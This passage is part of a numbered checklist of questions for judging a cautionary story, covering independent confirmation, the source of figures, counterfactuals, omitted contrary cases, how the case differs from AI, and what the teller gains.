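3. Does anyone else confirm it without relying on that account?
4. If there is a number, who worked it out, and what does it measure?
5. If the story says that someone prevented a disaster, what else would have had to go wrong?
6. Which similar cases ended differently, and why did the writer leave them out?
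7. Which difference between this case and AI would do most to change the lesson?
8. What does the teller gain if people believe it?
9. Is there a better documented case that makes the same point?
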